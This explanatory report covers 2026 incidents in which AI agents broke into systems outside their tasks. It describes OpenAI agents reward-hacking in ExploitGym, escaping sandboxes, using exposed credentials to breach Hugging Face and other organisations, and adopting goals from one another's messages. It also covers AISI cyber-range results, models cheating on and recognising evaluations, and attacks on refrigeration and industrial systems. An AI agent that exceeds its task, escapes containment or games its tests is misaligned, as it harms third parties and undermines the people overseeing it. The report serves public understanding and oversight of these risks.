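In its account, OpenAI recalls an early example from a boat-racing video game. The program playing it learned to score by collecting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. The game contained nothing worth breaking into, so the shortcut did no harm. Agents that can operate a computer have more ways to take shortcuts. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received a high score. Another agent had to publish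 a post with a particular time on it, but the practice website offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time there.

In both cases the training process rewarded the break-in. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and says the rewards may have contributed to the July attack. OpenAI's caution is justified, because a rise during training doesn't prove that the rewards caused what the model did months later in a different setting.

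Reward hacking can lead to a crime without hostility because the score doesn't count harm to outsiders. If a stranger's password helps the agent past an obstacle and the grader doesn't penalize using it, training doesn't discourage the model from using it. A person who knowingly did what these agents did would be committing a crime, but nothing in the agents' reasoning suggests that they aimed to harm anyone. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

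Impossible tasks make this worse because agents cannot complete them honestly. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work on a task, the more likely they were to join the board. An agent that reported a task as impossible and stopped would have been harmless, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to do that.

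The pursuit of a score explains less well why some agents took risks for the others. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, to help the group learn about the scorer. Some of these volunteers had little to lose because they had already seen the flag, which would disqualify them under the agents' mistaken theory of the scorer. OpenAI suggests that agents also took these risks because their training had rewarded working together and because they adopted goals from one another's messages.

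People set the agents' goal, but the agents chose the target and the methods. Some agents came closest to choosing a goal themselves when they did work for the group that no longer helped with their own task. That work was still meant to help agents pass OpenAI's test, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI system would wage a campaign of its own.

### Other targets, other companies

Abdullahi (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, reports that OpenAI's agents accessed four other public services during the July incident in which they attacked Hugging Face. One of their routes was a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents took control of the application and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face, although Modal says its own platform stayed secure.

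More cases emerged in the autumn. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes agents taking over a German wiki forum. *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by the start of October. Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical". According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had taken months to discover or disclose them.

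Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also found that its models had hacked real systems in tests before release.

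The AI company Cohere said in October that Qwen3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. An attempted upload is less serious than a break-in, and Cohere's claim needs independent confirmation because the two companies are rivals.

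These disclosures show that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, but they don't establish which company's models are the most dangerous, because a company that searches its records carefully and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that doesn't look.

### The objection that these were only tests

One objection is that these incidents show that companies ran some tests badly, and are weak evidence of what an AI agent would do in ordinary use. OpenAI asked its agents to hack, removed their safeguards and gave some of them impossible tasks, and Anthropic's tests had the wrong settings.

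Good evidence supports part of this objection. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its commercial products use, and it reports that this could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task by a factor of more than 100. It also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, on records from the July attack. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and has an interest in reassuring its customers, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due only to how it presented the results. The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often a customer's coding agent would break into another company.

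The attack on Hugging Face was real, even though it began in a test. The company's servers were not part of ExploitGym, its staff had not agreed to a test, and the agents took real passwords. Agents have therefore been observed choosing and attacking a real target that nobody had assigned.

The behaviour began during ordinary tasks rather than hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first signs came in May, when an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some linked files and tried to break out to the internet to fetch them. A few days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking other agents for it. Another agent, looking for the same file, used a Hugging Face login it had found exposed online. Nobody had asked these agents to attack anything. They were missing files they needed for their work, which is a common situation in office work.

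The reduced safeguards also matter less than they appear to. Developers have to train and test a model before releasing it, and they will often want to measure its abilities with the safeguards off. During that period, its safety depends on the sandbox and the people watching it. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon. People who run such a model themselves may not add any safeguards.

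On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent still got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to a complaint filed by California, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task inside a simulated network before the model's release. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on systems outside its task, although nobody had asked for one. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

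No real system was at risk, so this result is demonstrated rather than observed. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks were also off, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the public version of Astra. But the simulation showed, as the July attack could not, that the tendency had not disappeared as models improved. The newer model attacked outside its task more than four times as often as the older one.

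### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating an unfair competition law. It argues that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous, ran them in an environment that could not contain them, and misled the public about its precautions. It asks the court to order changes and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

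The most widely reported claim is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), this figure comes from what OpenAI officials told Bonta's office. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit.

The number does not mean 80 successful attacks, as IBTimes UK points out, although some summaries presented it as a count of attacks. The attorney general's office itself calls the Hugging Face breach "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 break-ins. A loss of control can be much less serious than a break-in. For example, the agent that contacted a chatbot on 20 September had escaped its sandbox, but nobody has said that it damaged the chatbot or stole anything from it.

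The number could also understate the problem, because the Hugging Face intrusion involved about 700 agents and may count as a single incident. Calculating a failure rate from the 80 incidents would require knowing how many runs OpenAI carried out and how the company decides that it has lost control. For each incident, an investigator would want to know whether the agent reached an outside system, whether it got past a security barrier to do so, and what it changed or took.

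Press reports of the complaint give partial details of some incidents. According to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten*, agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public software library, and its operators had to suspend new registrations for a time. That would be a disruption even if the agents stole nothing. The complaint also mentions the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports an allegation that agents gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If true, this is among the most serious cases, because the people in those databases had no connection with AI testing.

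The court has not yet tested any of these allegations, but OpenAI has conceded some of the facts behind them. The state says the company ignored warnings before the July attack. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, after which OpenAI kept the tests running. OpenAI's technical report describes both the alert and the decision to continue. The dispute is about whether that decision was an understandable mistake or unlawful negligence, and how much OpenAI has told the public.

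OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in a statement to NPR, reported in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his claim that the problem is widespread, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate, which California has asked the court to decide.

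OpenAI's claim to have been open is harder to assess. It gave METR and Redwood unusual access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their investigation covered only late June to 13 July. California complains that when it demanded documents about the wider set of incidents, OpenAI sent a 14-page letter about matters already public. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the state can ask the court to make OpenAI hand over its records of the other incidents.

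## What tests show about AI hacking ability

Tests are a better measure of AI hacking ability than real attacks, because outsiders seldom hear about real attempts that failed. In a test, researchers set the goal, run the same agent several times and count the failures. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag tasks like those in ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in one program or small system to get the flag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* grades such tasks by the kind of person who could solve them. The easiest require a technical background but little knowledge of security, while the hardest, called expert tasks, require ten years or more in the field. No model could complete an expert task before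 April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

A model that matches an expert's score on hacking tests can't necessarily do an expert's job. Test designers pick a system and make sure it contains a flaw, whereas a real intruder may spend hours on a machine that turns out to be no use. Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these test tasks are too simple and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising and measuring whole attacks.

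### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including finding other machines, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and working out how an unfamiliar program functions. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

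*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs in which the agent works in the same loop as the library's coding agent, but on a computer with standard attack tools. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, far more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding program condenses the earlier record as the run goes on. AISI scores the agent by how far along the route it gets before the tokens run out.

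Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three runs out of ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, though AISI later counted three of ten. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed six.

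The average and the number of complete runs measure different things. An agent that stops at step 22 of 32 has shown considerable skill but hasn't reached the database. The steps also vary in difficulty, so the agent hasn't necessarily done two thirds of the work.

A second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished in three of ten attempts. An AI has therefore completed an unaided attack on a network with industrial controls, though only in a simulation with no defenders and with the attacker already inside the network.

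### The 80% time horizon

To track progress, AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of the longest tasks it can complete 80% of the time. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed at four out of five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself may take more or less time.

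AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It then ran successive models on the tasks and fitted an exponential curve to the best models' results. In November 2025, AISI estimated from the curve that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

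Suppose the best model has a horizon of three hours. To reach 20 hours, the estimated human time for The Last Ones, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 6.7, which takes about 2.7 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, that would take about 13 months. At the earlier rate of eight months per doubling, it would take about 22 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they are a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks are too easy to show which. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for a range. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

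The trend doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview. METR's figures for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But a curve fitted to a few models over about a year and a half doesn't explain why they improved, so it can't show when the improvement will slow down or speed up. The tests were also self-contained exercises, and a real 20-hour intrusion may be harder than a 20-hour exercise.

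AISI found that the length of test tasks that AI models could complete was doubling, but politicians have already overstated this result. Liz Kendall, then the UK's business secretary, wrote to business leaders in April about the speed of progress, and Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* gives AISI's finding as "frontier model capabilities are doubling every four months". Nobody has shown that successful break-ins, or the damage they do, double at the same rate.

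### Five attempts at 30%

An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a reliable model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing an attack, as the first Mythos Preview result suggests for The Last Ones. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success in five runs is about 83%.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect or predict the result of another. Attempts against a real target may not be independent. For example, a model might always be able to take over three companies in ten and never the other seven. Its overall success rate would be 30%, but sending it against one randomly chosen company five times would still give only a 30% chance of success, because if it fails once, it will fail at the same obstacle every time. Defenders may also notice the first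 attempt and fix the weakness it targeted. But an agent that keeps notes could learn from its failures, making later attempts more likely to succeed.

Ten runs are also too few to establish that the chance is 30%. With three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in five independent runs could be from about 30% to over 99%.

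### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has weak defences, and its designers planted the flaws that make up the attack route. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it.

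Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research domains, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software on the machines that detects and blocks attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, helped review the design. The agents had to gain administrator control of the research domain, and nobody had planted a way to do it.

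OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in tokens, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The agents worked rather like security researchers, guessing how a protected service behaved, designing experiments to check, and building or repairing tools when the existing ones didn't work. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

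AISI made the task easier by mistake, because an error in the simulated router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The agents had no login details and still had much to do, but the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from the internet. AISI plans to correct the error and test agents from both inside and outside the network.

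### From a range to a real network

The main thing both ranges lack is human defenders. Nobody watched Zero Energy for suspicious activity, disconnected a machine or changed a password during the attack. The Last Ones doesn't penalise an agent for actions that would set off an alarm. In a real company, someone on duty who knew how to respond to that alarm could stop the attack within minutes.

AI models may be improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, gives the model an average of 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On multi-stage attack scenarios, the average rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. The evasion tasks were part of a set of only 22, so this evidence is tentative, though it fits Google's observation that attackers' agents are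 fast but easy to notice.

Real networks are also more complicated. Most organisations check logins through a cloud service, which Zero Energy lacks, and many have old or custom-built equipment that may barely appear in a model's training data. AISI had to turn off some of Windows' protection for stored credentials because the protection didn't work well in the simulation. The $168 also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to pay for. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, but a criminal would first have to bypass those safeguards or steal access to an unrestricted version, and then find a way into the network.

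Some of the differences make real networks easier to attack. Employees reuse passwords, and companies forget about servers still connected to the internet. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

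The July attack on Hugging Face supports him. GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, took part in that break-in, though in a smaller role and with the help of exposed login credentials. Such accidents are common, but a simulation without careless users doesn't include them. A company can't assume it is safe from a model just because the model failed on a hardened range.

Haigh doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The result does demonstrate that AI can take over a small hardened network unaided. Doing the same while an alert security team is watching is buildable but not yet demonstrated, and the weak evasion scores suggest that the ability to avoid detection may be hard to add.

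Cheating and test recognition can also affect the scores. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have, although finding a shortcut in a test environment can be a hacking skill too. Models may also behave differently if they recognize that a task is a test. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

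### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a set of internal rules called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for a model to count as "Critical" in cybersecurity:

- The model can find zero-days and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention.
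- The model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

The rating triggers stronger safeguards during development and before release. It describes what a model could do with the right tools and access. It doesn't mean that anyone has attacked critical infrastructure with the model, or that the model would do so unprompted.

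On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it made Astra the first model to receive the rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data might have included material about these flaws, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a file was enough to let an attacker run commands on the computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

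Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in a widely used database system and on an up-to-date mobile device. But it solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular says Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

That seems to conflict with a rating defined by attacks on hardened systems. The conflict may arise partly because the two companies draw the line between "hardened" and "fully hardened" in different places. OpenAI has strong evidence for a browser and an operating system, but two examples are weak evidence for "many" critical systems. The second condition looks better supported since December, because the agents in Zero Energy received only a goal and worked out the attack themselves. AISI considers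 its results consistent with the Critical rating, according to ENTER.CO's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. The rating was a reasonable precaution in September, but it doesn't mean that Astra can break into anything.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the same rating. The model was able to run its own code in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's evaluation remained unsolved.

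Customers can't use these abilities in full. In OpenAI's tests of whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying may still get some help from GPT-6 Astra, although each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice and close the account.

### Models that anyone can run

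The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy. Users can usually train away the model's refusals. The developer cannot monitor them or recall the model, and no company can cut them off by closing an account.

Open-weight models trail closed models by several months. Those released between January and September 2025 matched the hacking skills of closed models six to ten months older. By mid-2026, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well on isolated tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On the ranges, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges to test on.

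In July the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about where Opus 4.6 had been five months earlier, and completed one run in ten. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The gap was much wider in writing exploits. The leading American models achieved full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of either test.

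Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. AISI puts the cost of a full run through a range at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if they all stalled at the same step. V4-Pro doesn't get as far on The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new.

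Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking skills during 2027, assuming that they continue to lag by four to six months. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3's failure to write a single full exploit suggests that the hardest skills may take longer to spread. Most documented criminal use of AI still involves closed models, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, but the PaperCut attacker used an open-weight model from DeepSeek.

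### What defenders gain

A model that can find software flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's makers. The makers have some advantages over attackers because they own the source code, don't have to hide, and often get access to the best models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave large technology companies a head start on fixing the flaws that Mythos could find. OpenAI and Irregular are reporting the zero-days from their tests of Astra to the people who maintain the software.

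In one of the few figures available for repairs, the UK government says frontier AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across its systems in two pilot schemes, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many of them ordinary scanning tools would have caught. The pilots do show that AI can help repair vulnerabilities on a large scale, as well as find them.

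AI can also help defenders during an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Defenders sometimes need models without strict limits because analysing an attack can look much like preparing one. When OpenAI tightened its restrictions for GPT-6.2, it acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

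Finding flaws faster helps only if organisations patch them before attackers can exploit them. Haigh therefore tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. Some old systems can't be updated. If they are connected to the internet, the NCSC advises replacing them or taking them offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside.

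## Whether hacking can do what terrorism does

On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 shops and food businesses in France and made the fridges heat up. Many of the controllers were old models that no longer received security updates. The attack ruined large amounts of food and started at least 15 fires, but the press reported no injuries. Hackers can therefore damage physical things on a large scale. Whether they can do what terrorists do with bombs and guns depends on how often hacking leads to injury, lasting destruction or public fear.

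### The refrigeration attacks

Many shops run their fridges from a central controller that is connected to the internet so contractors can check temperatures remotely. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reports that the attackers reached these controllers and triggered long defrost cycles. A manager in Normandy found his freezers at 40°C and threw away €3,000 worth of food. ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports that a cold room at a supermarket near Bordeaux reached 50°C and set off the sprinklers, which flooded the stockroom.

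On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, for sabotaging supermarket refrigerators. The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026) summarises the evidence in a joint report by French intelligence and cyber agencies. Investigators traced the digital infrastructure behind the sabotage to the unit, found that the method resembled its earlier intrusions, and recovered traces of Farsi. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026) adds that the French report implicates a second Guards unit, Shahid Shoostari, although the foreign ministry says Shahid Kaveh carried out the attack. France also accuses the hackers of disrupting several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". Iran calls the accusations "baseless", according to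 KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

Traces of a language are weak evidence because an attacker can plant them. Shared infrastructure is harder to fake, and the unit has a record of similar attacks. In 2023, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh*, it broke into controllers at American water facilities, many of which still had default passwords. The French evidence is more useful for identifying who carried out the October attack than who wanted it. In The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy cyber director at the FBI, says the choice of targets looks more Russian than Iranian and that another state could have hired the unit. She cites no direct evidence for this.

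News stories often combine the October attack with other incidents that may have different causes:

- In early November, someone tampered with fridges in at least 11 European countries. The French attribution does not cover this wave, as Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026) points out. A Belgian refrigeration contractor believes that the attackers used the October method, according to ITPro's *A freezer should never accept an instruction to heat to 50°C*. That is weak evidence of a single culprit, because by then anyone could have known that the method worked.
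- In August, fridges failed at six or more shops on US military bases. Investigators suspect a cyberattack, but the Pentagon has not confirmed one.
- The Dutch retailer Ahold Delhaize reported a security problem on the day the French attack became public. Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) treats this as a separate attack, on the company's own network rather than its fridges.

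The October attack could count as cyber-terrorism under Denning's 2000 definition, since it destroyed property and may have had a political purpose. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, interprets Iran's strategy as "sowing panic in Europe". Maura Conway, who studies terrorism and the internet at Dublin City University, writes in her article *Against Cyberterrorism* (2011) that Denning later restricted the term to attacks by non-state actors. That definition excludes sabotage by a military unit.

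The distinction is hard to apply when states hide behind supposedly independent groups. Shahid Kaveh has posed as vigilante hackers under names such as CyberAveng3rs. According to CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, Danish military intelligence accuses Russia of orchestrating the pro-Russian group Z-Pentest's 2024 attack on a water utility.

### From a login to physical damage

Getting into a network is only the first thing that an attacker needs. The attacker must also reach the control network, know enough about the physical process to cause harm, get past the safety equipment, and do damage that staff can't quickly undo. The best documented attacks got different distances along this route:

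| Attack | Blamed on | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iranian enrichment plant, 2009–10 | United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges put out of service |
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Russia | About 225,000 customers without electricity for up to six hours |
| Kyiv substation, 2016 | Russia | About a fifth of the city's electricity lost for an hour |
| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Russian state research institute | Emergency shutdowns, no injuries |
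| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Group linked to Russia | Remote control of many sites lost and a turbine stopped, but heat and electricity supply continued |
| French refrigeration, 2026 | Iran | About 700 sites hit and at least 15 fires |

Attackers get in by many routes. In Ukraine in 2015, they emailed infected documents to power company staff months before the attack and stole their login details. At a Polish plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people, attackers got in through a private section of a mobile phone network, which the plant's equipment used to communicate. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), by Poland's national incident response team, found that a wrong setting let any device on that section contact the others. Many Polish organisations have the same setting. In France, the attackers could reach the fridge controllers directly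 from the internet, so they had little left to do once they got in.

Power plants and factories usually separate the office network from the control network. The Iranian enrichment plant had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably arrived on a USB stick that somebody carried inside. An attacker without someone to carry the malware in has to find a computer that connects the two networks. Smaller sites may not separate them. The Swedish grocery chain ICA says all 23 of its affected stores had connected their fridges outside the chain's centrally managed network, according to TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

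An attacker who can send commands must also know which ones cause harm. Stuxnet's developers knew how fast the centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, could safely turn. The program occasionally changed their speed and showed the operators recordings of normal readings, so the machines seemed to be failing by themselves. Few people have this knowledge, and much of it applies to only one plant. Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* cites an earlier analysis which found that even a minor change in the target's configuration can make an attack useless.

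In *On Cyberwar Hype*, Schneier quotes a paper by Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney that places cyber weapons on a spectrum, from generic tools that do little harm to highly specific ones that can do a lot. The freezer attack was close to the generic end, because everybody knows that heat spoils food and many shops use the same controllers.

Some attackers know more than that about refrigeration. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a survey from the Russian security company, describes an attack on an Israeli food plant that made a refrigeration unit fail and release its refrigerant into the air. The attackers' knowledge of the equipment and its safety weaknesses surprised Kaspersky's analysts. But not all attackers who want to sabotage a plant know how. The same survey describes malware for Israeli water treatment plants that was too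 crude to use.

Dangerous plants also have safety equipment that works independently of the normal controls and shuts the process down if, for example, the pressure rises too far. At the Saudi plant, attackers reached this equipment and tried to install a program now known as Triton. The safety controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, as designed. If Triton had worked, the attackers could have let a dangerous fault develop unchecked. They would still have had to create the fault, and some protections, such as spring-loaded relief valves, don't depend on a computer. The French fridges had far less protection, since their controllers accepted an instruction to heat to 50°C.

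A cyberattack does lasting damage only if staff can't reverse its effects. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. The 2016 attackers also tried to disable devices that protect grid equipment, which might have caused damage when engineers restored the power, but that part of their software failed. A day-long blackout of a large city would be much worse than what either attack caused. At the Polish heating plant, operators responded so quickly that customers kept their heat. But hacking can cause lasting destruction, as Stuxnet did. In a 2007 test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory also wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it commands over a network.

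### Disruption, lost services and direct killing

The costliest computer attack on record did not need to reach any industrial equipment. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that made computers unusable, through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. The 2025 attacks on two British retailers were smaller but still cost far more than the French freezer attack. The Co-op lost more than £200 million in sales, and Marks & Spencer's operating profit fell by about £300 million. The head of Intermarché, one of the French chains, put the October losses at tens of millions of euros nationwide. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that an attack can be expensive without breaking machines.

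Disrupting a service that people depend on can kill them, though the link is often hard to prove. In September 2020 ransomware disabled a university hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city. Her treatment started about an hour late, and she died. German prosecutors investigated the attackers for negligent homicide but could not show that the delay had caused her death. The evidence is stronger in a London case. In June 2024 ransomware hit a company that runs blood tests for the city's hospitals. A patient died after the attack, and the hospital trust named the long wait for a test result as one of several contributing factors.

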